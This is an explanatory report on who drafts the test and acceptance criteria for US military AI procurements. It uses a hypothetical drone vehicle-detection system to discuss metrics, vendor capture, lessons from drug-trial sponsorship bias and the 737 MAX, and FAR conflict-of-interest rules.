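# Who writes the test and evaluation criteria for military AI systems

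## How the Pentagon buys and tests AI, and which documents hold the criteria

The US Department of Defense buys AI systems through much the same chain of documents that it uses for trucks and radios. In these documents, officials write down what the system must do, how testers will check it and what result counts as a pass. These criteria determine which companies can compete and when the government owes payment, and they largely determine whether troops receive something that works where they have to use it.

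The criteria are spread across several documents, each written by different people. For a system that finds vehicles in video, for example, headquarters staff approve a sentence describing the need, an engineer turns it into a percentage, a contracting officer ties that percentage to a payment, and a test team chooses the test video. The original need can get lost at any of these steps. At several of them, the people who know most about the technology work for a company that hopes to sell it.

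The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. One of the oldest is Maven, a project from 2017 that detects objects in imagery and video. Suppose the Air Force now wants similar but smaller software that scans the video from a drone and marks every vehicle for a human analyst.

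### Who takes part

The program office runs the purchase from day to day. Its manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and its engineers turn the military need into measurable properties. The contracting officer has the legal authority to sign the contract and change its terms. A "lead command" represents the people who will use the system.

Each service also has test agencies that are separate from its program offices. The Air Force's Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the Army's Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force run operational tests. The test office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of major acquisition programs, as GAO explained in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). But in May 2025 the Secretary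 of Defense ordered the office to cut its civilian staff. A purchase as small as the vehicle finder might never reach the office for review.

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) writes department-wide guidance on AI, while the military services do most of the buying. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO from the Deputy Secretary of Defense to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who now supervises both the office that promotes AI adoption and the office that checks developmental testing. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial technology with military uses and buys it mostly through prototype agreements, which are exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules.

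Staff at federally funded research centers help write and explain test guidance. These centers, such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, are nonprofits that give the government technical advice under long-term agreements and do not sell products. Experts from those two centers taught the Pentagon's own material on testing AI in *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), a webinar from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing workforce.

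### From a need to a fielded system

Until recently, a joint process reviewed requirements from outside each service. In August 2025 the Pentagon's leaders ordered an end to that process in the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*. They told the joint council to stop validating the services' requirement documents as far as the law allowed, and made each service responsible for its own. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the replacement process to 15 January 2026. For a purchase like the vehicle finder, the officials who approve the requirement now belong to the service that wants the product. It is unclear whether the old reviewers were good at noticing when a vendor had influenced a requirement.

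The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), which Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi signed in July, sets out the service's new procedure. A command whose need falls outside the service's top-down plan first asks permission to pursue it, then writes a Mission Needs Statement about the operational problem. A System Attribute Requirements Document then lists the performance attributes that would close the gap, including the minimum for a first delivery. Software has its own form, the Software Capability Needs Statement. For each document, the lead command heads a writing team, a "gatekeeper" at headquarters circulates the draft for comment, and senior requirements staff validate it.

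Niemi says the aim is to start from problems instead of "pre-conceived solutions", which should make it harder to present a product as a need. The drafting teams are government staff from requirements, acquisition, budget and the commands. But Niemi also wants sponsors to attest that what they ask for is feasible, and companies have much of the knowledge about what is feasible in AI. The drafters get the companies' figures through white papers, demonstrations and answers to requests for information.

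The Air Force has a faster process for urgent needs, where delay would lead to deaths or endanger a main objective of an operation. It wants a first capability within six months, or within twelve if the product needs more integration. It normally considers only technology that has reached level 7 on the department's readiness scale, which is roughly a prototype that already works in realistic conditions. On that schedule, the drafters will mostly be describing technology that already exists.

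Once the service has validated the requirement, the program office writes the specification, the contract text that states the requirement in measurable terms. For the vehicle finder, it might require a recall of 85 percent, meaning that the software marks at least 85 of every 100 vehicles that appear. It would probably also set a figure for precision, the share of the software's marks that are vehicles. The remaining documents use these figures as their starting point.

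| Document | What it settles for the vehicle finder | Who usually drafts it | Who approves it | Where a vendor can supply text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Analysts must find vehicles in more drone video than they can watch | Lead command, with requirements, budget and acquisition staff | Air Force requirements staff at headquarters | White papers, demonstrations, feasibility figures |
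| Specification | 85 percent recall, from stated heights and in stated weather | Program office engineers, often with outside technical help | Program manager | Product data, comments on drafts; in some purchases each bidder writes the detailed work statement |
| Solicitation with evaluation factors | How much a benchmark score, price and experience count in choosing the winner | Contracting officer and program office | The official who selects the winner | Comments and questions on a draft solicitation |
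| Test strategy | Which tests take place, with which data and metrics | Program manager, with a working group of testers | Service acquisition officials; also the test office for programs on its oversight list | Descriptions of the model and its data; the vendor's own test results |
| Acceptance clause and procedure | Which result obliges the government to take delivery and pay | Contracting officer and program office | Contracting officer | The vendor often drafts the step-by-step procedure |
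| Operational test plan | Whether analysts who use the software find vehicles on realistic missions | Service operational test agency | The agency's own leaders; also the test office for programs on its oversight list | Little directly; training data and technical descriptions |

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the Department of Defense's test office issued for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, sets the rules for the test strategy and the operational test plan. Under it, a working group that includes AI specialists helps choose the metrics and tells the program office what testers need from the requirement, the solicitation and the contract. The contract matters because testers need the vendor's training data to judge how far their test video differs from it, and a vendor that never agreed to hand the data over has little reason to do so later. Under the manual, developers and testers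 share one test dataset so that both measure the model in the same way, and the testers withhold a second, independent dataset from the developers.

All this assumes that testers join before the important wording is final. GAO compared the department's test policies with the practices of leading companies. It found that early involvement of testers was largely missing from the policies for the two purchasing routes that receive most of the money for weapon systems, and from the documents of the programs it examined. GAO studied weapon systems in general, and the working group for AI may do better, but only if the program manager convenes it before the solicitation goes out.

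### Developmental, acceptance and operational tests

Developmental tests are meant to find faults while there is still time to fix them. Contractors and the government both run these tests, often together, and judge the results against the specification. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) says this kind of testing examines "compliance with contractual requirements". For the vehicle finder, engineers would run labelled video through the software, count hits and misses, and send the misses back to the developers.

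The contracting officer uses an acceptance test to decide whether a product meets the contract's terms. If it does, the government is legally obliged to take delivery and pay, even if people have since realized that they need something different. The vendor can also use the same testing to find faults.

Operational testing instead checks whether typical military users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions, for example with a tired analyst, a video link that drops out and enemy vehicles parked under trees. Only the government conducts these tests. The specification does not bind the testers in the same way, because they are evaluating whether users can carry out the mission.

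A vehicle finder can therefore pass the first two tests and fail the third even if nobody made a mistake in testing. If the specification left out dusk, nobody had to test at dusk. Such a failure is expensive because it comes late. According to GAO, the department has traditionally run its initial operational tests on units from early production, so the first real evidence of how a system performs in its mission comes after the government has started buying it. The department also encourages "integrated" testing, in which developmental and operational testers share plans and data. This can provide that evidence earlier, but it also gives whoever shapes the early data some influence over the later verdict.

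### Why AI criteria are harder to write

Recall depends on the test video as well as the software. Suppose the vehicle finder must reach 85 percent recall, and it finds 96 percent of vehicles on open ground and 60 percent of those under trees. On a test set with 800 vehicles in the open and 200 under trees, it finds 888 of 1,000, or 88.8 percent, and passes. On a set with 500 of each, the same software finds 780, or 78 percent, and fails. The choice of mix can therefore determine whether the software passes, and a specification that gives the percentage without the mix leaves the most important criterion to be settled later.

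Precision also depends on how many vehicles are in the video. Suppose the software finds 85 percent of vehicles and raises ten false alarms per hour. In an hour with 100 vehicles, it makes 85 correct marks and ten wrong ones, for a precision of 89 percent. In an hour with 20 vehicles, it makes 17 correct marks and ten wrong ones, and precision drops to 63 percent. A vendor who demonstrates the product over a busy highway can therefore report an accurate figure that overstates its precision in quieter places.

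For most equipment, engineers can fill the gaps between tests by calculation. If they know a truck's braking distance at 30 and 60 miles an hour, they can use physics to estimate it accurately at 45. Machine learning has no comparable theory. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense office that oversees developmental testing, explains that testers can interpolate only where they can describe how performance varies across conditions, and that this is difficult when a small change in input may change a system's output chaotically. Good results from 10,000 and 20,000 feet do not guarantee a good result from 15,000, particularly if the training data included little video from that height.

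A large random sample of video from one region and season still gives a sound estimate of average performance on similar video, but not on video from a different region or season. Testers can't use physics to extrapolate as they can with the truck, so they have to rely on the list of operating conditions (terrain, weather, sensors, targets, enemy tricks) to establish where the results apply. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the same office therefore advises testers to help write requirements from the start and to ask whether anyone could build a workable test program for each requirement, as well as whether it is testable in principle.

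After a system is fielded, the vendor may retrain the model, or the Air Force may fit a new camera whose video no longer looks like the training data. Department of Defense policy therefore requires the program manager to write down in advance what will trigger a new operational test after fielding. But the department, which adopted the name Department of War in 2025, also wants fast updates. In its January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange for vendors' latest models to go into service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for purchases. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, by Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney (2026), points out that this is difficult because the services routinely need three to six months just to authorize software for their networks. The 30-day rule fits publicly released models better than a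 custom vehicle finder, but the conflict between fast updates and slow tests affects both.

### The 2024 frameworks and the rules in force

In May 2024, the CDAO (2024) published four frameworks on what to test. The first covers the model itself, including its data, algorithms, resilience and how its performance drifts over time. The second covers the people who work with it, including their trust in the software and their mental workload. The third, on systems integration, covers whether the AI works with everything around it, and the fourth covers performance in real operating environments.

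For the vehicle finder, recall and precision on labelled video belong to the model framework. A program office could fill a specification with such numbers and still have no criterion for whether the analyst notices the marks, whether the marks arrive before the vehicle has gone, or whether the unit finds more vehicles than it did without the software. Model scores are the easiest for a vendor to supply, since it computes them anyway, so a specification that draws only on what vendors offer is likely to omit the other three.

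The frameworks don't set pass marks, so each program has to decide what score is enough, such as 85 percent. CDAO's resource page, *Testing and Evaluation*, describes each framework as a guide to what to consider in a test strategy. The services also have no shared standard of proof. Courtney found that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for sample sizes, statistical methods and hostile test scenarios, so a model that satisfies the Air Force has to be tested from scratch for the Navy.

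The frameworks were still on the CDAO's page in July 2026, but they are guidance. GAO distinguishes the department's policies, which require a course of action, from its guidance, which programs are generally free to ignore. The binding texts on operational testing are the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) and its accompanying AI manual. DOT&E, the test office, still presented both as policy in mid-2026 on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the vehicle finder but not a chatbot that summarizes intelligence reports.

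The criteria for developmental testing of AI are less formal. The Department of Defense has the 2025 guidebook and a companion for autonomous systems, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), but as of May 2026 the responsible office had no formally approved policy and referred readers to its guidance.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense law, requires the department to form a team under the CDAO's chief and to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and test procedures, by June 2027. Assessments of major AI systems are due by January 2028. Until the framework is ready, program offices draft criteria from existing guidance, and they learn little from each other. GAO reported in April 2026 that the department was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI contracts, such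 as which testing terms had worked, because its policies did not require it to. The CDAO may also struggle to help, because the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Some criteria come from political leaders instead of users or vendors. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* that the department's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance in October 2026 on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI purchases. These terms matter more for language models than for a system that finds vehicles, and somebody must also turn them into a test.

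### Capture, fraud and consultation

Capture means shaping criteria to suit a vendor's product instead of the user's need, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a program engineer who has seen one good demonstration, over desert at noon, may write those conditions into the specification because they seem normal. A command that needs to find vehicles in a forest will then get the wrong product, even though the vendor told no lies and broke no rules and the engineer was trying to do a good job.

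Fraud requires deceit. If the vendor had doctored its test results or paid the engineer to write "noon", investigators would handle it, and the remedy would be punishment. Capture seldom has a culprit to punish, so the remedies have to address who drafts the criteria, who reviews them and who supplies the data. Separate conflict-of-interest rules govern firms that help the government with drafting and may later want to bid.

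Consultation is lawful and, for AI, nearly unavoidable. Industry leads the technology and reportedly invested more than $250 billion in it in 2024, according to a figure GAO cites. A program office that consulted nobody might require a level of recall that no product can reach, or one that every product passed years ago. It would do better to ask several firms what they can achieve and under which conditions, then publish a draft so that firms can object if, for example, the drone's camera cannot deliver the required frame rate. If the objection is sound and the office corrects the number, a vendor will have changed the criteria to the user's benefit.

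Whether a criterion reflects capture depends on the reasons for it, which an outsider often cannot see. A criterion that only one product meets is suspicious, but the need may really be that narrow. It helps to ask whether the drafters can trace the criterion back to the mission, and whether they would keep it if the favored vendor dropped out. A reviewer can apply those questions to a truck's specification, because an odd dimension or a brand-name part stands out. But the vehicle finder's specification might read "85 percent recall on representative video" and name no product, in which case any vendor influence would lie in who supplied the video.

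## Choosing who drafts the criteria

The Air Force could ask any of five candidates to draft the criteria for its vehicle finder: government testers, a federally funded research center, a firm hired to evaluate AI, a civilian government body, or the company that wants to sell the software. None is an obvious choice, because few people both know the missions and have trained a model.

### The five candidates

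Government testers know how units operate, hold security clearances and can watch analysts at work. They gain nothing from a sale, although a service's own testers answer to leaders who may want the program to succeed. Their main problem is staffing. Senator Warren's office (2026), citing a GAO review of the Pentagon's test office, reported that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 after the 2025 cuts. GAO (2026) also found that halting one support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

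Former officials disagree about how much this matters. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, said the department would struggle to replace such specialists and would need more of them as it bought more AI. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall valued the office's independence but found it burdensome and thought some scaling back might make sense.

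Many of those specialists worked at federally funded research centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends such centers as assessors of advanced models. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But they do depend on the department. After Secretary Pete Hegseth ended contractor support for the test office, the Institute for Defense Analyses told CBS News that it had decided to shrink its workforce. A center in that position may find it harder to displease Pentagon leaders who want a program to pass than to displease a vendor.

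Hired evaluation firms specialize in building AI tests. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions about knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, experts curated the questions, and Scale withheld them from model developers and tested about 30 models on them. The best models answered roughly 67 percent correctly. This division of work seems sensible, but it wasn't quick, since the partners had announced their agreement 20 months earlier.

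Evaluation firms, some of which now write military benchmarks, may also have other business with the department. Scale is developing AI tools for two military commands in a project that includes Anduril and Microsoft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. A firm in that position could write the test for a partner's or competitor's product.

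Scale's government partner on DualChem was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page on the center says it leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and works with the Department of Defense on methods. It has unusual access to some models because earlier agreements let NIST receive major new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That access would help an office buying a chatbot much more than one buying software to detect trucks under trees. The center is also the industry's main contact in government, and its job includes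 opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology, so it has some stake in the companies' success.

The vendor knows its own model better than anyone else does and could start drafting tomorrow. It also gets paid if the model passes.

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Access to the model | Access to classified missions | Speed and cost | Stake in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | Strong on missions and test design, uneven on AI | Whatever the contract grants | Full, for cleared staff | Slow when short of staff; no outside fee | None in the sale, some in their service's program |
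| Federally funded research center | Strong on testing, often strong on AI | Whatever the contract grants | Usually, through its sponsor | Fairly quick if an agreement and money are in place | Relies on the department for income |
| Hired evaluation firm | Strong on AI benchmarks, weaker on missions | Whatever the contract or developer grants | Only for cleared staff | Can add people quickly; charges a fee | May also sell to the department, or work with vendors |
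| Civilian government body | Strong on general-purpose models | Voluntary agreements with some developers | Little; its own evaluations are unclassified | Depends on its other priorities | Also promotes American AI |
| Vendor | Best on its own model | Full | Limited | Fastest; often no separate charge | Earns money if the product passes |

### The case for letting the vendor draft

The strongest reason to let the vendor draft the criteria is that it has already seen its model fail. Its engineers may know, for example, that a vehicle-detection model counts trucks in a tight convoy as one vehicle, or misses small cars when viewing them from above a certain height. Government testers could spend months discovering the same problems, because such failures are often unintuitive, as the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points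 out.

A drafter without that knowledge can write a specification that excludes the best product. Suppose the Air Force requires 85 percent recall and counts every frame of video separately. To avoid false alarms, one product marks a vehicle only after detecting it for 20 frames. If each vehicle is in view for 100 frames, this product marks it in 80 of them, scores 80 percent and fails, even though it finds every vehicle. Another product marks nine in ten vehicles from the first frame and misses the tenth entirely. It scores 90 percent and passes. An analyst would probably prefer the first product, and its vendor would have spotted the problem in the draft immediately.

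The National Academies committee warned that the department could discard AI systems for missing a narrowly defined requirement, even if they did better than expected in tests. If an uninformed drafter sets an impossible requirement, honest companies might decline to bid, and the contract would go to a company willing to promise to meet it.

Separating developers from drafters also slows the work, and it is hard to write good criteria for a technology that none of the drafters have used. The committee concluded that AI testing needs "radically deeper" technical integration among designers, testers and users than traditional testing does. Project Maven's staff started partly from what the market could offer, searching the Pentagon's database of approved requirements for needs that commercial image-recognition software might meet and then linking products to those needs. Margaret Palmieri,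 as deputy chief of the CDAO, described a comparable approach to generative AI in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Rethinks Adopting Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*. Her office tried out models in military experiments and used the results to decide which metrics it wanted.

Supporters of vendor drafting can also argue that the other possible drafters have interests too. A service may want its program to look good, and an evaluation firm may want more evaluation work. A vendor's interest is at least easy to see, and its competitors have good reason to complain if a published draft favors that vendor.

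### The case against

A vendor that knows where its model fails also knows which test conditions would reveal those failures. Even when acting in good faith, its engineers will tend to list the conditions for which the company already has video and good results. The program office asked for the vendor's help because it didn't know which conditions to test, so it will struggle to notice what is missing.

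In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in particular to letting AI companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped create risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to accept. By that division, the vehicle finder's vendor can report that higher recall will bring more false alarms, but only the command can decide whether missing a vehicle is worse than exhausting an analyst.

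Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have blurred this distinction. Engineers traditionally use a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system meets a limit based on an earlier decision about acceptable risk. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses the safety case to set that limit. They also criticize the use of general benchmarks for military purposes. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, and no test of a "generic" vehicle would cover every design.

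They base their argument on engineering practice and company documents. They focus on general-purpose models and don't compare systems whose vendors set the thresholds with systems whose vendors did not. It is a good argument about who has the right to choose a threshold, but weaker evidence that vendors set lower thresholds in practice.

Research on "regulatory capture", in which companies bend public rules toward private interests, is broader in scope. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and managing the information that reaches officials in nine. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. But most did not believe that US policy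 on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues stress that officials need some industry participation for its technical expertise.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They examined news articles about large international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which likens the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are a reasonable source for cataloguing tactics but a poor one for learning how often those tactics work, since reporters are more likely to write about the cases that look bad.

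Most of this research is about laws and regulations, which attract lobbyists, journalists and opposing campaigns, while a specification for drone software attracts hardly any. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who recognize the gaps in their own knowledge turn for help to companies that have an interest in the answer. This probably also happens with military specifications. With fewer outsiders watching, a program office may be even less likely than a legislature to notice a one-sided answer.

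### What drug trials suggest

None of this work measures whether a test produces different results when an interested party runs it. Medical researchers have measured this for decades, because companies pay for many trials of their own drugs and published reports usually name the sponsor.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is the standard review of papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. It pooled the results as risk ratios, where a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups reported favorable results equally often.

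| Outcome, industry-sponsored compared with other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

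A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would too. The reviewers rated the evidence for this ratio as moderate in quality and the evidence on the studies' conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any inference.

The most useful finding for military testing is that the usual checks on study quality did not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups assigned patients to treatments or in whether they reported outcomes selectively. Industry studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A company can run a trial carefully and still choose a question that is likely to favor its product, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Likewise, a tester could count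 every hit and miss correctly on video that the vendor had filled with open desert.

Later research is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Trials with a public protocol (the detailed study plan) were no less likely to favor the sponsor. Publishing a vendor's test plan may help rivals object to it, but is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent bias in the vendor's favor.

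Sponsors don't always get better numbers, however. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found that the studies without industry money measured larger benefits. The industry studies still drew conclusions in favor of the drug more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the sponsors' influence may lie in how people interpret the numbers.

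The size of the effect doesn't transfer to military AI. Researchers can't assign sponsors to trials at random, so the effect may partly reflect companies paying for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. Companies may also leave disappointing results unpublished, which would raise the ratio without any change to a test. But a vendor that drafts AI criteria would probably have more room to influence the outcome than a drug company, which must still persuade a regulator it doesn't control. A vendor that sets both the test and the pass mark decides which results will satisfy its customer.

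### What the 737 MAX suggests

The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft makers do some certification work on its behalf, because the makers have the engineers and know the design. People give much the same reasons for letting vendors draft the criteria for military AI systems. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

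Several investigations examined how the aircraft had won approval. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing had used a simulator to check how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't face the many warnings that the crews in the accidents did.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had also withheld a simulator result from the FAA. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots took more than ten and judged the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the responding Boeing employees who did work for the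 FAA reported possible undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

The case supports part of the argument for vendors. Boeing's staff knew more than the FAA, and when Congress rewrote the rules in 2020, it kept delegation but tightened supervision. But the staff's knowledge did not help the FAA when it stayed inside the company. The same could happen with the vehicle finder if the vendor knew that analysts were slow to notice its marks but did not report it, or if it retrained the model after the test and described the change as minor.

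One disaster can't establish how often delegation fails, and some of the blame for this one belongs to deceit rather than delegation, since the Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The FAA also writes the basic safety standards itself and delegates much of the work of showing that a design meets them, whereas a vendor that drafts military criteria would be writing the standard too. An airliner crash brings a public investigation, but when a vehicle finder misses a vehicle, there may be no sign that anything went wrong, and any investigation may be classified. Mistakes in military criteria could therefore last longer than they did at Boeing.

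### A workable division of labor

The drug trials and the 737 MAX give little reason to exclude vendors from discussions of the criteria. In both cases, the problem was that the interested party controlled the test conditions and what others learned from the test. A program office can therefore take information from the vendor freely, as long as someone other than the vendor makes the choices that determine whether the product passes.

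The most valuable information a vendor can propose for the criteria is its system's known failure modes. The program office should ask every bidder for a written list, since a company may be more candid about weaknesses that its rivals share. To use the lists safely, the office can let a vendor's information add a test condition but not remove one. For example, testers add dusk if the vendor says its software performs poorly then, but if the vendor says dusk is unimportant, they check with the command.

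Vendors can also propose interfaces, such as the video format, the frame rate and the computing power the software needs. The main danger is an interface that only one company can use, so the office should publish the draft and ask other vendors whether they could build to it.

The command that will use the software should decide the operating conditions, because these describe the command's missions, not the product. It should also choose the thresholds, using the vendor's measurements. For example, the software might find 85 percent of vehicles with ten false alarms an hour at one setting, and 93 percent with forty at another. If an analyst needs 20 seconds to dismiss each false alarm, the first setting takes up about three minutes of every hour and the second about thirteen. The vendor can supply these measurements and testers can check them, but it is a military judgment whether finding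 eight more vehicles in every hundred is worth another ten minutes of an analyst's time each hour.

Testers should control the test data and the scoring. They can hire a firm to label video or ask a research center to design the sample, and they should listen if a vendor objects that frame-by-frame scoring penalizes a better product. But the testers themselves should decide whether the objection is right, before they see anyone's scores. For operational tests of major programs, a statute already bars contractors that took part in a system's development from helping to set the criteria.

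Even if the vendor is kept out of these decisions, a single government office need not make all of them. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI authorizes the director of the National Security Agency both to set the standards for identifying certain powerful models and to decide which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes this arrangement in a 2026 proposal because no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. For the vehicle finder, the command can set the threshold and a separate test team can measure the system against it.

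If a small program can afford only one independent piece of this, that piece should probably be the test video. A sample of about 1,000 vehicles, drawn independently from the kinds of missions the unit flies, would measure a recall of 85 percent to within roughly two percentage points. Even if the vendor has talked the office into a threshold that is too low, the command can still learn from an accurate measurement how well the system performs. It can't rely on the measurement if the vendor picked the video, even if the threshold is well chosen.

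## Conflict-of-interest rules for firms that draft requirements or tests

A company that the Air Force hires to assemble the test video for its vehicle finder may later want to sell the Air Force a vehicle finder. Federal purchasing rules restrict such sales because the company has an organizational conflict of interest, meaning that its other work or interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. Most of the restrictions are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing. Defense officials now use the wording that the FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, published in its *FAR Overhaul*.

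Conflict-of-interest rules work fairly well against a firm that is hired to write a test and later wants to sell a model, but much less well against a vendor that influences the criteria without a contract or while developing the product.

### Three kinds of conflict

A 2022 statute lists three kinds of organizational conflict of interest: biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposed rule from the Department of Defense and two civilian agencies, defines them most clearly but never took effect.

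Biased ground rules arise when a firm's work on one government contract has materially influenced the requirement, evaluation criteria or selection procedure for another. As with capture, the firm could then tilt the later competition in its own favor, "whether intentionally or not".

Impaired objectivity arises when a firm evaluates its own work or that of an affiliate or competitor. For example, a company that scores vehicle-detection systems and also sells one has a reason to be lenient with its own product and strict with the others.

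Unequal access to information means that one bidder has nonpublic information from the government that other bidders lack. A company that tested rival detectors for the Air Force might know where each one fails. Knowledge from a company's own market research doesn't count, nor does experience gained by doing earlier work well.

A single AI testing job can create all three conflicts, because a firm that writes a hidden test has set the rules, knows the answers and may also offer to score it.

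The rules in force, in Subpart 9.5, start from two principles instead of using the three names: preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. They then set out four rules for common situations.

### What the four rules prohibit

FAR 9.505-1 covers "systems engineering and technical direction", which means deciding what a system should be like and supervising the companies that build it. Its definition of systems engineering includes developing test requirements and evaluating test data, along with determining specifications, resolving interface problems and supervising design. A firm that does this work without overall responsibility for building the system may not supply the system or any major component, or work as a subcontractor or consultant to a company that does.

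However, the definition requires "substantially all" of the listed activities, and a firm that writes tests and evaluates the results does only two of the five activities listed for systems engineering. The rule therefore covers a company that runs the technical side of a program for the government, but probably not one that only builds a benchmark.

The contracting officer also has to decide what "the system" is. In one of the FAR's examples, a firm that directs work on a submarine's powerplant may not supply turbines or propellers, but it may supply the navigation equipment. With the vehicle finder, a firm that directed work on the detector could still sell route-planning software for the same drone if the officer treats the detector as the system, but not if the officer treats all of the drone's software as the system. Training data is harder to classify, since it is unclear from the FAR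 whether a dataset is a "major component" of the model trained on it.

FAR 9.505-2 is more useful for restricting a firm that writes tests. A contractor that prepares complete specifications for existing products may not supply those products for a reasonable period, which must be at least as long as the initial production contract. A contractor that prepares a work statement for a competition, helps prepare one, or provides material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to one may not supply the system or services it covers.

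That phrase matters for benchmarks because a firm can deliver a test suite without writing any of the solicitation. The rule should apply if the program office copies the suite's metrics and pass mark into its work statement a month later. It probably would not apply to a general research report on detection in fog that another office happened to use three years later.

None of the FAR's examples involves AI, but several are similar. A company that writes performance criteria for computer equipment cannot compete in the first purchase of that equipment. A company that defines the characteristics of a rocket fuel cannot win the contract to make it, and a company whose curriculum an agency adopts cannot run the training. In each case a hired firm described what good performance would look like. A benchmark with a pass mark also does this, so the same rule should apply to a firm that writes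 one.

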